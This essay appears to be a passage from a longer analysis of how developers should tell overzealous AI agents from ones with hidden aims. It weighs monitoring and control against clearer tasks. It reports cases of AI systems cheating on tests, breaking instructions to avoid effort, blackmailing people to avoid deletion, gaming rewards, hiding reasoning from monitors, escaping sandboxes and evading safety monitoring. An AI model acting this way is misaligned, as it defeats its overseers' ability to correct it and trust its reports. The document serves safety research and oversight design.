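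Retraining can also hide the aim if the developer penalises its visible signs. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), OpenAI found that when "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning were penalised, they became rarer, but most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to conceal their intent.

Retraining could make the monitoring record misleading. Suppose an agent attempts sabotage 100 times a month and its reasoning reveals 80 of the attempts, so 20 go unnoticed. After retraining, it makes 60 attempts, but its reasoning reveals only six. Alerts have fallen by more than 90 per cent, while unnoticed sabotage has risen from 20 attempts to 54.

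A developer can do this without meaning to. Anthropic discovered that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's chain of thought. It works hard to avoid such training for this reason. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the software. When it later added a live monitor to its riskier training tasks, it adapted the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

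### Treating an overzealous agent as hostile

The opposite mistake usually does less damage each time, but developers have many more chances to make it. Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that a Google DeepMind system monitored a million tasks by the company's internal coding agents, and that most of the events it flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness. A team that opened a sabotage inquiry into each flagged event would spend most of its time on agents that needed better instructions.

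That time could be spent on other work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes such inquiries as so laborious that many false alarms would make them unworkable. It also warns that sensational stories about AI make a real case harder to believe.

Meanwhile, the impossible task or vague instruction remains, and the next agent to receive it will be under the same pressure. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for that pressure inside three open models. They used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before an agent cheated.

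An alarm based on this pattern would be a poor detector of bad intent. In gpt-oss-20b, the pattern distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so the alarm would also go off when an agent failed honestly. In Qwen3.6-27B, moderate suppression of the pattern reduced cheating, but stronger suppression led the agent to read failed tests as passed. A developer who relied on suppression and left the task unchanged could end up with an agent that reports success on a task that has no solution.

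### A calculation with invented numbers

To compare the two mistakes, suppose a developer can choose between two packages of remedies. Mandate remedies are clear instructions, well-fitted permissions and a way for the agent to give up. Hostile-agent remedies are adversarial monitoring and control protocols. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and include both the burden of the remedies and the harm the agent still does.

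| Remedies | Cost of the remedies | Harm if overzealous | Harm if it has its own aims | Total loss if overzealous | Total loss if it has its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate remedies alone | 1 | 2 | 100 | 3 | 101 |
| Hostile-agent remedies alone | 8 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 23 |
| Both | 9 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 21 |

The figures are based on the assumption that monitoring and containment prevent much of an overzealous agent's damage, but that the agent keeps making the same mistakes and failing the same tasks. Defining tasks more clearly also helps a little against a hostile agent, because staff have fewer false alarms to investigate.

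Let p be the probability that the agent has its own aims. The expected loss is the average of the two totals, weighted by how likely each case is. For mandate remedies alone, it is 3(1 − p) + 101p, or 3 + 98p.

| Remedies | Expected loss | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate remedies alone | 3 + 98p | 4.0 | 7.9 | 22.6 |
| Hostile-agent remedies alone | 14 + 9p | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
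| Both | 10 + 11p | 10.1 | 10.6 | 12.2 |

Using both packages is better than using the hostile-agent remedies alone, whatever p is. Adding the mandate remedies costs 1 and prevents 5 units of harm if the agent is overzealous, or 3 if it is hostile. Even a developer convinced that an agent is hostile should therefore repair its broken tasks.

The choice between both packages and mandate remedies alone does depend on p. The two are equal when 10 + 11p = 3 + 98p, which gives p = 7/87, or about 8 per cent. Below that, the extra safeguards are expected to waste more than they save. They waste 7 if the agent is only overzealous (10 − 3) and save 80 if it is hostile (101 − 21), and the 87 is the sum of these two amounts.

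This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a hostile agent could do ten times as much harm under each set of remedies, the developer should use both once p exceeds about 0.8 per cent. If cheaper monitoring halved the cost of the hostile-agent remedies, the threshold would fall to about 3.4 per cent. Those remedies may be worth using at a very small p for an agent that can change its developer's training software, but may never be worth using for one that can only read a calendar.

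Nobody knows what p is for any current model, but there are reasons to think it is low. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* reports that scheming or sabotage appeared in some tests only when the prompts encouraged agency, situational awareness or hidden goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.1, facing deletion, blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent when the prompt no longer included a line about continuing to pursue its goals, which a critic of the blackmail study had singled out. The essay also lists ten alarming behaviours with harmless explanations, but they were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often the harmless explanation is right.

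Counting incidents is also the wrong way to estimate p. If 99 of 100 flagged events turn out to be overeagerness, p is not necessarily 1 per cent, because an aim learned in training would be present in every copy of the model, and a copy with that aim can still make ordinary mistakes on most days.

### What a diagnostic test is worth

A developer who is unsure might test the agent first and add the hostile-agent remedies to the mandate remedies only if the result is positive. Suppose p is 5 per cent, and the test detects 80 per cent of agents with their own aims and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the others. The table shows the chance of each outcome multiplied by its loss, both for this test and for one that detects only 20 per cent of agents with their own aims.

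| Outcome | Loss | Share of expected loss, 80% detection | Share of expected loss, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own aims, detected | 21 | 0.04 × 21 = 0.84 | 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 |
| Own aims, missed | 101 | 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 | 0.04 × 101 = 4.04 |
| Overzealous, false alarm | 10 | 0.095 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.095 × 10 = 0.95 |
| Overzealous, cleared | 3 | 0.855 × 3 = 2.57 | 0.855 × 3 = 2.57 |
| Total | | About 5.4 | About 7.8 |

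Without a test, the best choice at this p is to use mandate remedies alone, with an expected loss of 7.9. The good test reduces that to about 5.4, so it is worth running if doing so adds less than 2.5 units of loss. A positive result raises the probability that the agent is pursuing its own aims from 5 to about 30 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to about 1 per cent.

If a hostile agent recognised the test and behaved well during it, detection could fall to 20 per cent. The expected loss would then be about 7.8, making the test nearly worthless. After a negative result, the probability that the agent was hostile would still be about 4.5 per cent, hardly different from before the test. If detection fell below about 17 per cent, acting on the results would be worse than not testing, because the false alarms would add more to the expected loss than the few detections would remove. The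 danger in practice is that a developer could mistake this test for one with a high detection rate.

Developers therefore need to know how often their tests catch a model that is hiding something. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* to measure this. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty, and does not confess to it when asked directly. An investigator can try a method on these models and count how many behaviours it finds. The count may overstate how well the method works on real cases, since a fault that developed by accident could be harder to recognise than a designed one.

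Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* discusses a way to get evidence from a model that passes every audit. Investigators would train a second model on the suspect's outputs and then audit the second model. They would learn something even if only part of the misalignment carried over. To hide it, the second model would have to inherit the ability to fool audits almost perfectly, because one slip could expose it. Redwood notes that the method could fail if a tendency to hide evidence also carried over strongly.

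### How researchers tell confusion from scheming

*Model Incrimination* uses a simple procedure in which researchers read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the prompt or the environment to test them. Because nobody can check an explanation directly, they look for several independent experiments that support the same one.

The procedure is meant to establish whether the model knew it was doing wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. This distinction differs from the one between exceeding a mandate and pursuing an aim of one's own. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the company was off limits, so their conduct would count as misalignment even though they mostly wanted to pass a test.

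Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small file. The check blocked the save because the library was already full of errors. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi broke its instructions so that it could save the file without fixing every error, sometimes remarking that fixing them would be a lot of work.

Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers described the situation in the third person, Kimi never recommended leaving the errors alone. It should sometimes have done so if it had sincerely thought that was the right choice. The researchers also let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi showed no tendency to choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut, though a model that knew it had done wrong might have done so.

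They concluded that Kimi has a real disposition to put in less effort, and that there was no substantial evidence that it knew it was defying the user. They are less sure of the second conclusion, because Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

Changing one condition at a time can also mislead. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance, and the model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35 per cent, but the rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. The model gave many reasons for its warnings, and the most frequent was not the one with the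 largest effect.

The same caution applies to a model's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 kept writing that its internet was simulated, but Anthropic found several places where the model had noticed signs that it was real and reasoned that its next step would work either way.

A sceptic could object that researchers who try enough changes will always find one that stops the behaviour, and can then call the model confused. This objection has some force, and the best protection is to decide beforehand which changes are fair. Researchers can test for confusion by telling the model more clearly what the user wants, but not by telling it to avoid the harmful action, because a model that was never confused might obey too.

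An agent may also keep misbehaving under clearer prompts without having a hostile aim. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompts did very little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the researchers had it play against a human. The artificial setting can be the problem in other ways, and Gerson and Aditya advise researchers to invest in ruling these out in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. For example, cheating on an impossible task with no honest way out reveals little about a model's motives, because almost any motive could lead to it.

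These methods depend on reasoning that people can read. A monitor may only need to answer a fixed question, such as whether the agent is trying to deceive someone, but an investigator has to work out which questions to ask, and the real explanation may be one nobody would have guessed. In one of Aditya and Gerson's cases, DeepSeek R1 deceived people to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it.

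### Whether safeguards should depend on intent

WorkOS's *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026) argues that the most important controls don't require anyone to infer intent. WorkOS sells access-management software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its example is good. Anthropic had an agent that investigated faults in live systems and could read their logs but not change them. During one incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived and asked another internal system to write a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live.

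Security teams usually look for employees with a motive, such as debt or resentment, and would have found nothing suspicious about this agent. A narrow task and a checkpoint before any irreversible step work even if no one knows the agent's motive. They also take effect soon enough, whereas investigating the agent's reasons would take too long to protect anything, because an agent can finish a series of irreversible actions before a reviewer opens the alert.

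The strongest argument for blocking agents based on their actions, without waiting for proof of intent, is that a capable future agent with its own aims would act when it had a plausible excuse. A safeguard that required such proof would work worst against the agents that matter most. Even in ordinary cases, Google DeepMind's head of security, Four Flynn, expects it to become harder to tell whose direction an agent is acting under, let alone whether its actions match what that person wanted, according to the Miami Herald. Blocking by action doesn't require settling either question. Anthropic says of auto mode that a model that conceals its reasoning can still be caught if what it does breaks a rule.

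Those who want to know the cause reply that blocking an agent's actions does not change the agent. Anthropic writes that containment and monitoring do not address why a model acted as it did, and its training provides an example. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic traced the notes to training tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer, so it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. A permission system could not have corrected this behavior, because the model had not tried to do anything forbidden.

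Anthropic also tested its explanation by training a model on 80 of its real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce such conduct, and it shows developers what to repair. During the freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its training tasks for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them.

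A mistaken diagnosis can lead a developer to choose the wrong remedy. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic first suspected that later training had encouraged blackmail, then settled on a gap in that training. Under the first theory, the developer should find and remove the harmful rewards, but this would achieve little if the problem is a gap, which the developer has to fill by adding the missing training.

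Forrester denies that models have intent, but it still recommends defining an agent's values and objectives at the outset, along with technical limits. So a person who thinks talk of a model's intent is confused can still want to know what caused its behaviour.

The case for blocking first is convincing while an agent is running, and few who favor diagnosing first would dispute it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes that investigators examine only the most suspicious incidents, after a monitor has flagged them. The case for diagnosis is stronger once the agent has stopped and the developer must decide whether to run it again. Even the strength of a block depends on the cause, as the deleted monitoring code illustrates. WorkOS accepts that controls designed for overeager agents will not be enough once models learn to hide their reasoning, but it expects the underlying limits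 on identity and access to remain useful.

A harder objection is that developers under commercial pressure would keep using a model even if investigators proved it was misaligned. According to the essay, though, they have options between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. They could accept slower work under closer monitoring, or give the safety team more staff and computing power. A company might also act out of self-interest, since a model that sabotages research slows the company down.

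### Acting before the cause is known

The calculation suggests that a developer can start immediately by repairing the task, stating the limits and giving the agent a way to stop, because these steps take little effort and are useful on either diagnosis. If the agent then misbehaves less, the developer should not treat that as proof that nothing else was wrong.

How much protection to add depends on what the agent could do if the mild diagnosis were wrong. Shah and Flynn recommend reviewing low-risk, reversible actions afterwards and blocking especially dangerous ones. They compare this to a driving instructor who trusts the student but keeps a second set of controls. A developer following this advice would reserve the most expensive safeguards for agents whose potential harm lowers the threshold in the calculation, and would have some protection in place while investigators were still working.

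Investigators will need evidence that is easy to lose. At a minimum, the developer has to keep the full session record and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent was using live websites, another model may have to simulate the sites' responses. The developer also has to keep the agent's model available to investigators under secure conditions, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack.
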